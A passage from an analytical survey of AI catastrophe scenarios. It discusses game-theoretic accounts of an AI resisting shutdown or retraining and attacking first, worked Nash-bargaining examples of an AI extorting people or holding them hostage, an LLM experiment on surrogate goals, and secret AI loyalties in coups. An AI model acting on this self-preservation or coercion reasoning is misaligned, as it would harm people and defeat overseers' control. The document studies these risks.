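Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also think that trade could keep the peace, but they don't expect it to happen by itself. Under current law an AI is property. Its owner can shut it down or retrain it, and will want to if its goals are even partly wrong. The AI has reason to resist, and since a half-hearted attack would invite revenge, each side has reason to strike first and disable the other permanently. They illustrate the situation with these payoffs:

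| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Neither side could rely on a contract in which each promised not to destroy the other, because there might be no court left to enforce it after somebody broke it. But courts can enforce a small deal, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, which is slightly more than either could get from a successful surprise attack.

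The sum doesn't discount the future. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is too optimistic. If each deal counts for only *δ* times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI would have to value gains a year away at about 80% of present gains, which a fairly patient AI would do, but with one deal a year, almost nobody would be patient enough. Trade therefore has to be frequent or valuable to be worth more than conquest, and Salib and Goldstein do imagine billions of deals.

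Two further conditions must hold. First, neither side can know in advance when the trading will end. If they knew, each would want to attack just before the last deal, and therefore just before the one preceding it, and so on back to the start. An AI that planned to replace its human suppliers on a particular date would create this problem if they found out. Second, both sides must expect peace. If either thinks the other is about to attack, attacking is still its best move, even when long-term trade would make both richer.

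There is some evidence that trade has this effect on people. Salib and Goldstein cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but most of the people involved presumably had other objections to killing their neighbours, so the results don't show how much trade would restrain an agent with no such objections.

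Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, puts more weight on the losses from fighting. He thinks an AI with goals unlike ours would probably negotiate, because both sides usually lose more in a war than in a settlement. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side's expected share from fighting is 40%, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%.

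The even odds matter a great deal in this example. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning the same war, fighting would be worth 76% to the AI and 4% to humanity, and a peaceful settlement could leave people with anything from 4% to 24%. If the AI could win with smaller losses, the upper limit would fall too. People can't negotiate for more than the AI saves by not fighting them, which could be less than they need to live on.

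Barnett says that rational parties go to war mainly when they are unsure of each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep an agreement, or want something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AIs. His case seems weakest on trust. An AI that grows stronger every year would have less to lose by breaking an earlier agreement, and people who expect this have a reason to attack while they still can.

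An agreement could still be cruel. Salib and Goldstein point out that if people could destroy AIs whenever they liked, their offers to AIs would sound more like threats. The same would be true of a much stronger AI's offers to people. Their model doesn't let either side threaten the other to get better terms, so it can show that peace is advantageous but not that the terms would be decent.

The economist Joshua Gans has a simpler reason for optimism. He argues that people value AI development too much to slow it down, so they would have no reason to threaten a superintelligence, and it would not need to kill them in self-defence. This may be true of AI as a whole, but it is less reassuring for any particular system. As Salib and Goldstein observe, an owner whose AI shares 40% of his goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so he is still a threat to the first AI, however much he likes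 AI in general.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if an AI can defeat people while losing almost nothing, if human labour loses its value, or if the AI is short of the same energy that people need to stay alive. They think only an extraordinarily powerful AI would have nothing to lose from war and nothing to gain from trade.

### Pay or punishment

Self-interest can restrain cruelty only if whoever decides to be cruel also suffers the resulting losses. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after rich Jewish merchants for their money. They quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who describes the Inquisition as quite independent and says it spent its victims' property on finding more victims. Foreign merchants grew wary of dealing with the Portuguese, because an arrest could wipe out whatever the prisoner owed them. Portugal lost trade as a result,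 while the Inquisition kept the money it seized. An AI made up of many semi-independent agents, each with its own quota to collect, might have similar trouble acting on its encompassing interest.

Even an AI that bore all the losses caused by its cruelty might gain from some of it. Thompson considers an AI that enslaves people, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the total it could extract over time. He says that self-interest would shield the slaves from "gratuitous cruelty", but only "insofar as torture reduces human output". This is a sensible reason to expect the AI to avoid cruelty that only damages workers, but not cruelty that makes them produce more.

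The formula for taxing has the same gap. In it, *s* is low on the assumption that people work mainly for what they get to keep, and so stop working hard once they have lost everything. But if the AI took everything every year, used punishment to keep people working, and still got 7 a year after paying for food and guards, *s* would be 7 instead of 2. The condition for taxing would then become 3*δ* ≥ 4, which no *δ* below 1 satisfies. Spending on better guards, or workers slowing down and breaking their tools, might reduce that yield by 3 a year. This would lower *s* to 4 and make taxing the better choice again for any *δ* of at least 0.67.

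So in the model, either arrangement can be better for the AI, depending on how well punishment works as an incentive. If ruling by fear does yield 7 a year, a more patient AI has more reason to choose it. Ruling by fear is worth 5 more to the AI than taxing at a *δ* of 0.5, and 13 more at 0.9.

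## The view that suffering has strategic uses: threats and experiments

Thompson's miners are worth keeping alive for as long as they dig more cheaply than a machine would. A hostage, by contrast, is valuable because somebody cares what happens to him, so he stays valuable even if he is old, ill and no good at any job.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, and writers close to it argue mainly that an AI could have strategic reasons to cause suffering. They mostly agree with Yudkowsky that an AI is unlikely to want suffering for its own sake. But DiGiovanni argues that when AIs with different goals fail to reach a compromise, they may cause outcomes the other side hates as a tactic, even if none of them wants the harm. An AI's indifference to people doesn't protect them from this, because the tactic depends on someone else caring what happens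 to them.

### Two kinds of target

An AI can threaten the people it wants something from, for example by telling engineers that it will hurt them unless they keep a power station running. This works only on people who have something to give. The AI can also hurt or threaten people, even those who have nothing it wants, to put pressure on a third party who cares about them, such as a government or another AI.

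Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that, in a conflict with an actor that dislikes suffering, creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort it. They also favour giving an AI a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. They warn that if this goal were to reduce suffering, which might seem an obvious choice, any other superintelligences could coerce the AI in the same way, by creating suffering.

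A powerful AI that cares about humans gives other AIs a reason to take humans hostage, since they could use the hostages to put pressure on it. If every powerful AI were indifferent to humans, this would not work. This is a problem for the hope that a friendly AI would protect people from unfriendly ones. Christiano argued that an AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, but that slight care might also be enough for its enemies to use people as hostages.

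The victims in Sotala and Gloor's example are newly created minds, and an AI that could create billions of them might not bother to capture humans. Humans would have one advantage as hostages, because everyone already knows they can suffer. A rival may reasonably wonder whether a program that appears to be in agony feels anything.

### Bargaining with a threat

The mathematician John Nash worked out in 1953 how threats should affect a bargain between two rational parties. Suppose an AI and a group of people have 100 units of something to divide, and neither gets any unless they agree. Their positions are identical, so each gets 50. Now suppose the AI can inflict a loss of 60 on the people, at a cost of 10 to itself. When the two sides can transfer units freely, Nash's solution gives the AI

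$$x_A = \frac{V + d_A - d_B}{2}.$$

Here *V* is the total to be divided, and *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are what the AI and the people end up with if the talks fail. *V* is 100. Without threats, *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are both zero, so the AI gets 50. With the threat, *d*<sub>A</sub> is −10 and *d*<sub>B</sub> is −60, so the AI gets (100 − 10 + 60)/2, or 75, and the people get 25.

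The formula comes from choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing, (*x*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(*V* − *x*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>). The product is largest when both gain the same amount. In the example, the AI goes from −10 to 75 and the people go from −60 to 25, so each side is 85 better off than if the talks had failed.

The AI gains half a unit for every unit of harm it can threaten, and loses half a unit for every unit it would itself lose by carrying out the threat. A threat therefore helps the threatener only if carrying it out would hurt the target more. If the people didn't mind what the AI did to them, *d*<sub>B</sub> would be zero, and the AI would get 45 by threatening them, less than it would get by asking for half.

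People can make threats too. Suppose they could cut the AI's power supply, which would lower its payoff by 30 and theirs by 10. If the talks failed and both sides carried out their threats, the AI would end up with −40 and the people with −70, and the formula would give the AI 65. Because they can retaliate, the people regain 10 of the 25 they had lost.

When an AI uses humans as hostages, it bargains with someone who cares about them. Suppose this is a rival AI that gives some weight *w* to human welfare, so that a loss of 60 to the hostages counts as a loss of 60*w* to the rival. If *w* is 0.5, the first AI gets (100 − 10 + 30)/2, or 60. The first AI gains from the threat whenever *w* is more than one-sixth, so extorting the rival can be worthwhile even if the rival cares much less about the hostages than they care about themselves.

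An AI could threaten to kill people instead, so a threat of suffering is useful only if it gets the AI more. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Many of the patients had only imagined these conditions, but their answers suggest that people might give up more to avoid prolonged suffering than to stay alive. If they put the loss at 80 instead of 60, the AI would get 85 instead of 75. However, prisoners need cells and guards, and if these raised the cost of carrying out the threat from 10 to 30, the AI would get 75, no more than it would by threatening to kill. Another advantage of keeping hostages alive is that the AI can use them again.

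In Nash's model the threat works, so the AI never has to carry it out. Once the people have accepted 25, the AI would gain nothing by spending 10 to harm them, and both sides prefer this settlement to the alternative. The strategy is still cruel, because it works through fear, and people who lived under such a threat for years would suffer.

### When threats fail

If the people refuse, hurting them would leave the AI worse off by 10. An agent that considered only what happened next would back down, and people who knew this would ignore its threat. Nash saw this problem and assumed that something forces both sides to carry out their threats.

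An AI may be better than a person at making a threat credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its research agenda on bargaining between AIs, gives the example of deploying subagents that are bound by instructions others can inspect. An AI could let its victims read those instructions and see that the subagent cannot back down, whereas a kidnapper can only insist that he means what he says.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) represents credibility as a number *α* between 0 and 1 and multiplies both sides' losses by it. If the AI's threat is half credible, *d*<sub>A</sub> becomes −5, *d*<sub>B</sub> becomes −30, and the AI gets 62.5. Harm occurs when the two sides disagree about *α*. If the AI has committed itself to carrying out the threat but the people think it is bluffing, they will refuse and it will hurt them. An AI with many hostages might also hurt a few early to remove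 doubt, so a threat against a third party could cause suffering even if it eventually succeeded.

A threat can also fail when the target believes it, because the threatener may not know how much the target would give up to avoid the harm. Suppose an AI makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand of each person. Half of them would lose 60 if it carried out its threat and the other half would lose 20, but it can't tell which are which. If it demands 18, everyone pays and it gets 18 per person. If it demands 55, half of them pay and the other half refuse, and it has to spend 10 to hurt each one who refuses. It still averages 22.5 per person, so it will choose the larger demand, knowing that it will have to hurt half of them.

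Finally, two sides may bind themselves to incompatible demands. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, each of two AIs can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can quickly verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before finding out, and neither successor can compromise. If each has also bound itself to punish a refusal, the punishments follow automatically. Neither AI wanted this, and either could have avoided it by waiting, but waiting is risky if the first to commit gets the better deal.

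DiGiovanni notes that such a conflict leaves all parties worse off, so they have a reason to avoid it. He expects it to remain possible, though, because the known causes of war between rational humans would also apply to AIs. How much suffering to expect depends heavily on how often threats fail, and there is very little evidence for estimating that in agents nobody has built yet.

### What force cannot take

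Threats get things from someone who could refuse. Suppose people hold 100 units of some resource. If an AI could seize them all by using up 2, it would end up with 98, so it would have no use for a threat that got it 75. The stronger an AI is compared with people, the more things it can seize, including land, metal, computers and electricity.

A powerful AI couldn't seize some things. One is effort, because a prisoner has to choose to do physical or mental work. Another is consent, in a broad sense that includes passwords, signatures and public statements of support, though an AI could often get these in other ways, such as by forging a signature or tricking someone into revealing a password. The third is anything held by another power of comparable strength. Here a threat may be the least risky option, because the alternative is a war the AI could lose.

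The argument about threats against third parties depends on the AI having rivals to extort. Bostrom's singleton would have none, so it would need threats only to get effort and consent from humans. If several AIs shared the world for a long time, human hostages could stay useful as leverage between them even after human labour had become worthless.

### Refusing to give in

The obvious response to extortion is never to give in. If an AI knows that people will refuse whatever it does, it can expect to gain nothing and lose 10 by carrying out its threat, so it does better to make no threat and accept an even split.

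A policy of refusing threats works if the AI believes people will stick to it and learns of it before binding itself. If *q* is the chance that the AI makes the threat and carries it out anyway, refusing leaves people with an average of 50 − 110*q*, since they get 50 if the AI is deterred and −60 if it isn't. Giving in leaves them with 25, so refusing is better if *q* is below about 23%. That leaves a fair amount of room for error, but a more frightening threat leaves less. If the loss were 600 and the AI's terms stayed the same, *q* would have to be below about 4%.

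A government might manage to keep a policy of never giving in to threats, but the parents of a kidnapped child probably wouldn't. People could build an AI negotiator that was incapable of giving in, but it would need to distinguish extortion from ordinary bargaining. Suppose an AI says it will flood a valley unless the inhabitants pay it not to. If it wants a reservoir, paying it to build elsewhere may be a good deal for everyone. If it has no use for a reservoir, this is extortion, but it will claim to want one anyway. A negotiator that refuses every such demand will therefore turn down some good deals, but making exceptions will encourage extortionists to lie about what they want.

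Sotala and Gloor discuss Yudkowsky's proposal to build AIs that never contain a complete description of human values, so that no small error could make them pursue the opposite of what people want. Such an AI couldn't work out which states of the world we would consider worse than death, and Sotala and Gloor note that this would also make it harder for others to extort it by creating suffering. But an AI that can't recognise the worst outcomes isn't well placed to protect people from them.

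### Surrogate goals

A less drastic proposal is to assume that threats will happen and make them harmless when they fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

Suppose Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him, and a competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his company unless it leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent in advance to care about Alice burning her own $100 exactly as much as it cares about the advertisements. Burning the money is the surrogate threat, and preventing it is the agent's surrogate goal. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent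 refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

A protective AI could do the same for people. If it cared as much about a rival wasting energy as about the rival hurting a million hostages, the rival could extort it by threatening to waste energy. In the bargaining example, the extorting AI would still get 75, so the surrogate goal would not prevent the extortion. It would only reduce the loss from 60 to zero when the bargaining breaks down.

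The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a change like this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Another example would be two AIs simulating a war and honouring the result instead of fighting a real one. The approach is attractive because neither side has to become more generous or agree with the other about what would be fair.

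The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that a surrogate goal should be unrelated to what the target really cares about. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could use a single death threat against both that goal and her own wish to live. Even when the two goals are unrelated, he might threaten both to make the threat as large as possible.

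There can also be a cost in bargaining power. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, the threatener attacks whichever goal is cheaper to attack. If *p* is the chance that it carries out the threat and *T* is the harm this would do, the surrogate saves the target

$$p \cdot T \cdot P(\text{surrogate cheaper})$$

on average. Take a *T* of 60 and an even chance that the surrogate is cheaper, and the saving is 30*p*. But a cheaper threat is a stronger one. If attacking the surrogate costs the AI 4 instead of 10, the AI's share of the bargain rises from 75 to 78. People lose 3 in half of all cases, or 1.5 on average. The surrogate goal is therefore worth having only if the AI would carry out its threats more than about 5% of the time. This problem disappears if both threats cost the same, which is why Bob chose $100 for both.

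The threatener also has to cooperate, so it needs to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. It may also worry that people will bargain harder if they know that a breakdown would only lead to some money being burned. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers a condition under which an agent must demand exactly what it would have demanded if the other side had rejected the scheme. It may matter whether the AI's demands are fixed before or after it gets the surrogate goal. An AI that already has the goal will be cautious about provoking threats against the surrogate, because it minds them. Designers who fix the AI's demands before giving it the goal don't have that reason to be cautious.

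Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. If they forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed all the humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone to ask. A misaligned AI might abuse this exception, though the Center thinks the added risk would be minimal.

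For human victims, the main limitation of surrogate goals is that humans can't adopt them. Nobody can decide to mind burning banknotes as much as being hurt. Surrogate goals could protect people who have an AI negotiate for them, or hostages whose protector is an AI, but they would do little for someone whom a powerful AI threatens directly.

### An experiment with language models

Using surrogate goals requires getting a real system to adopt one, which is harder than it sounds. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first experiments on this.

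The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, correcting its drafts by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

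The model had to advise the victim whether to give in, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times for each scenario. They wanted it to advise giving in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally done for the ordinary one. If it had advised paying to stop the rumours in 14 of 20 samples, it should advise paying to stop the money-burning in about 14.

They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second used three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version, with nothing to indicate the change. The third method was the same, except that it used a model trained specially for the rewriting. The fourth was to fine-tune a model, or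 train it further on examples, to give the desired responses directly. In the main tests of this method, they trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

An agent that cares about burning money might try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat. To check for this side effect, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but there was no threat. In these scenarios, the model should have behaved as it did before.

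| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5%, or over 10% if the model answers without reasoning first |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |

The ranking in the middle column was the same for all the models. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method because it does nearly as well as fine-tuning on threats and barely changes the model's other behaviour. The simple prompt considerably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more of the questions, but it did not affect GPT-4's scores. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite the threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

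The models were already old when the results came out, and newer ones might well follow the simple prompt better. A more lasting reason for caution is that the researchers had to shape the behaviour they were trying to preserve. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. Nobody knows how well the method would work on an agent that had developed its own policy toward threats.

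The experiment also used fixed pieces of text as threats, with no Alice to choose them, so it couldn't show whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. They also note that real victims can do more than pay or refuse. For example, Bob might answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning banknotes would be.

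### Experiments on people

An AI that makes threats would benefit from knowing more about its victims. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, the AI averaged 22.5 per person because it couldn't tell who would lose 60 and who would lose 20. If it could tell, it would demand 55 from the first group and 18 from the second, everyone would pay, and it would average 36.5. The information is therefore worth 14 per person. If the AI could get it only by frightening people and watching what they did, it would have a reason to frighten them.

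Bostrom's AI studies conscious simulations of people out of a broader interest in human psychology. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might also simulate the history of life on Earth, for example to find out why we see no other civilisations and whether it should expect to meet any. DiGiovanni adds that detailed simulations could improve many kinds of forecasts, so agents with very different goals might want them. He thinks an AI might leave the suffering in a simulation because removing it would make the simulation less accurate or take too much trouble.

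Most of the suffering in a simulated history of life would be incidental. If a simulated gazelle could flee from a lion without feeling anything, the AI would learn just as much. The AI would need the suffering itself only for experiments on feelings such as fear.

An AI that wanted to study human fear would already have an enormous written record of how frightened people behave, in letters, court transcripts, medical notes and the memoirs of hostages. An AI that has read all of it might learn little from frightening anyone else. The record is a weaker guide to how people would respond to something unprecedented, such as a superintelligence. It also would not always show what a particular person would do, or reveal a secret that only he knows, which is usually what a state wants when it interrogates a prisoner.

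The AI might also be able to predict people without creating anything conscious. A model of a frightened person need not feel fear, just as a model of a storm produces no rain. Sotala and Gloor say it is unresolved what consciousness and suffering require, and their worry depends on the answer. If fairly simple processes can suffer, an AI that doesn't care either way could create suffering by accident whenever it modelled somebody closely. If suffering needs something special, such as a particular kind of self-model, the AI could probably leave it out of most simulations, though it would have no reason to do so unless this saved computing power.

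This kind of curiosity should also run out. A survey of 100 people estimates a percentage to within about 10 points, a survey of 10,000 to within 1 point, and a survey of a million to within a tenth of a point. Eventually the AI would gain more by using its resources for something else than by running another experiment. But an AI with a modest goal may have no better use for those resources. Bostrom's hypothetical AI that wants only 32 paperclips could keep recounting them forever. It might also keep studying anyone who could one day interfere with the paperclips, even if each study taught it almost nothing.

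Real people would make poor experimental subjects for an AI that could use simulations instead. They are slow, they need food, and the AI couldn't reset them to try something slightly different. An AI that wanted to experiment on living people most likely couldn't yet simulate them well. It would probably also be weak enough to fear discovery.

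## The view that the danger lies with the people who direct the AI

Some researchers worry less about what a misaligned AI would want than about what its operators would want, because people have motives for cruelty that an indifferent AI lacks. A dictator who enjoys frightening people, or thinks they deserve it, may never stop, while an AI that frightens people to learn how they behave should lose interest once it has learned enough. If these researchers are right, an AI that does what its operators ask could be worse for its victims than one that escapes human control.

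### Sadism and revenge

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) begins with the personalities of Hitler, Mao and Stalin. The authors describe such people using four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellians manipulate others to get power or money, narcissists crave admiration, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. People have these traits to different degrees. Many like to see a politician they dislike trip, but few would enjoy watching someone being tortured, as Mao's biographers say he did.

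Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy make a ruler less reluctant to be cruel when cruelty is useful, while sadism gives a ruler a reason to be cruel even when cruelty serves no other purpose.

Such people may be more common among the powerful than in the general population. Althaus and Baumann suggest that they want power more than most people do, and that anyone unwilling to betray or murder is at a disadvantage in a lawless country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in 1,000 is seriously sadistic, and that sadists are ten times as likely as other people to end up in charge of a powerful AI. About 1% of operators would then be sadists. If fifty people each controlled such an AI, the chance of at least one sadist among them would be

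$$1-(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 0.39.$$

If one person controlled the only such AI, the chance of cruelty would be just 1%, but nobody would be able to stop him. If there were fifty operators, the other 49 might be able to stop a cruel one.

The evidence that personality matters this much is fairly weak. Historians diagnose dead dictators from a distance, and they look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did a lot of harm. Power may also corrupt people who started out normal. Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly done more damage than individual personalities, but they reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused much less harm. This is a fair point, although both men took over a more settled state than Stalin did.

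Revenge and punishment are more common motives than sadism. DiGiovanni thinks that few people want suffering for its own sake, but that many believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to reform them or deter others. Hostility to outsiders can strengthen this belief. The belief appears throughout history, so he doesn't expect it to disappear unless people argue against it. An operator who holds it needn't have an unusual personality and may have public support.

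Most people who believe in deserved punishment also believe that punishment can be excessive, and many of them support laws against torture. The danger comes from an operator who has lost this sense of proportion, or who can define disloyalty as the worst crime.

Revenge is also an exception to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI could find something better than a human for almost any purpose. A dictator who wants to punish the general who betrayed him won't accept a substitute, and killing the general quickly wouldn't satisfy him because, like the schoolyard bully, he wants the suffering itself.

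An AI could also acquire human motives. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might learn vengefulness from human writing, and gives Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an early example. He also describes a "near miss", in which developers try to make an AI care about reducing suffering but get one detail wrong. The resulting AI would care a great deal about suffering, but might try to increase it. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake in an AI with real power could produce cruelty that its operators didn't want and that an indifferent AI would have no reason to commit.

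### Why rulers need their subjects

Most cruel rulers have had to restrain themselves toward the people they relied on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their citizens tolerably well largely because they can't function without citizens to pay taxes, run the offices and fill the army. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police.

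A government's ability to be cruel depends most on its soldiers and police officers. If it badly mistreats the groups its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. An individual officer can also refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both checks by taking over much of the security forces' work. An AI that its operators fully controlled would not build its own following or refuse an order out of conscience. It could also spot protests before they began.

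Mancur Olson argued that a "stationary bandit", who settles among villagers and taxes them, has an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity because he takes a share of what they produce. On this view, a person who directs a powerful AI is like a bandit who has replaced the villagers' labor with AI. He loses his interest in how they are doing because he no longer needs their work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly describes neglect. People who can no longer earn money may be unable to afford land or energy, even if nobody wishes them harm. But when people's work is no longer needed, rulers also have less reason to avoid cruelty. A ruler who beats his subjects today may lose their work, their taxes and eventually the loyalty of the men who carry out the beatings. If machines provide the work, the revenue and the loyalty, his only remaining costs are prisons and guards, and the guards may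 be machines too.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. States that live on oil revenue, which economists call rentier states, can often do without the money their citizens make them. They tend to neglect schools and other public services because educated citizens add little to the state's income. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, and Norway about 30%. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to face an even stronger temptation to neglect their citizens, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells and might one day run out of oil.

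They use an example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog to show how differently such rulers can behave. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
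| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers spend money on whatever keeps them in power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, and good hospitals were one way to win people over. If fear of revolt explains the hospitals, an AI that could prevent any revolt would take away the reason for building them.

Norway is a more encouraging case. It saved its oil money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that countries that already had strong democracies did not. So institutions can restrain a government that no longer needs its people's taxes, if they are in place before the money arrives. But Norway's soldiers and officials are still human, so its example doesn't show what would happen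 without them.

All of this depends on AI being able to replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. If progress stalled when AI could do office work but not police work, a cruel ruler would still need human officers, who might refuse to obey.

### Coups without accomplices

Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to intend harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, considers a faster route, in which people seize power deliberately. Throughout history, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many other people to help, or at least not to interfere. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this need.

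Suppose a plotter needs twenty commanders to go along with him, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty agree is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If AI systems loyal to the plotter replace eighteen of them, he needs only two people, and his chance rises to 81%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a plot may succeed without all of them. Even so, replacing commanders with loyal AI leaves fewer people who might refuse.

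Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, and if those systems helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to design weapons, break into computers or plan a takeover. The authors recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving a few people sole access to the most powerful systems.

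A coup of this kind combines the two concerns above. The person who attempts it has shown he is willing to take power by force, so he is more likely than the average politician to have the traits that worry Althaus and Baumann. Once he has won, he depends on very few people, and he starts out with many enemies.

### Would such a ruler still use violence?

Even a ruler who can easily be cruel needs a reason to be. If he doesn't enjoy making people suffer and only wants to stay in power, violence is one of several ways to do so, and some evidence suggests that dictators increasingly prefer the others.

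The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that modern autocrats have largely replaced terror with the manipulation of information. These rulers pretend to be competent democrats and keep violence limited and well hidden. By Guriev and Treisman's count, the share of dictators who ruled mainly by fear fell from about 60% of those who came to power in the 1970s to less than 10% of those who came to power in the 2000s, while the share who ruled mainly by spin rose from 13% to 53%.

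This is a large change, and it suggests that rulers don't naturally choose terror when they can manage without it. But Guriev and Treisman attribute the change partly to international trade, foreign pressure and the growth of economies that need educated and creative workers, who are hard to keep productive through terror. An AI that did the work of educated people would weaken this last reason, and a ruler strong enough to ignore other countries would have little reason to worry about trade or foreign pressure. Better propaganda, however, would reduce the need for terror by making spin more effective.

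*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) explains how better surveillance could lead to more repression. A dictator often can't tell who his real enemies are, because almost everyone claims to support him, so he buys off the whole population with benefits. Once he can identify his enemies through surveillance, he can arrest them and stop buying off everyone else.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, ten would organise a revolt. Giving everyone benefits worth 1 costs the ruler 1,000 and keeps the district quiet. Jailing one person costs 20. If the police can only narrow the suspects to 200, jailing them all would cost 4,000, so the ruler pays for the benefits. If cameras and phone records narrow the list to twelve, jailing them costs 240, and he does that instead. Twelve people go to prison, two of them by mistake, and the other 988 lose their benefits.

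Xu tested the theory on Chinese counties with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places that got digital surveillance with changes in other places over the same period. Surveillance was followed by more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods, which fits the theory. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If officials installed surveillance where they expected trouble, arrests might have gone up there anyway.

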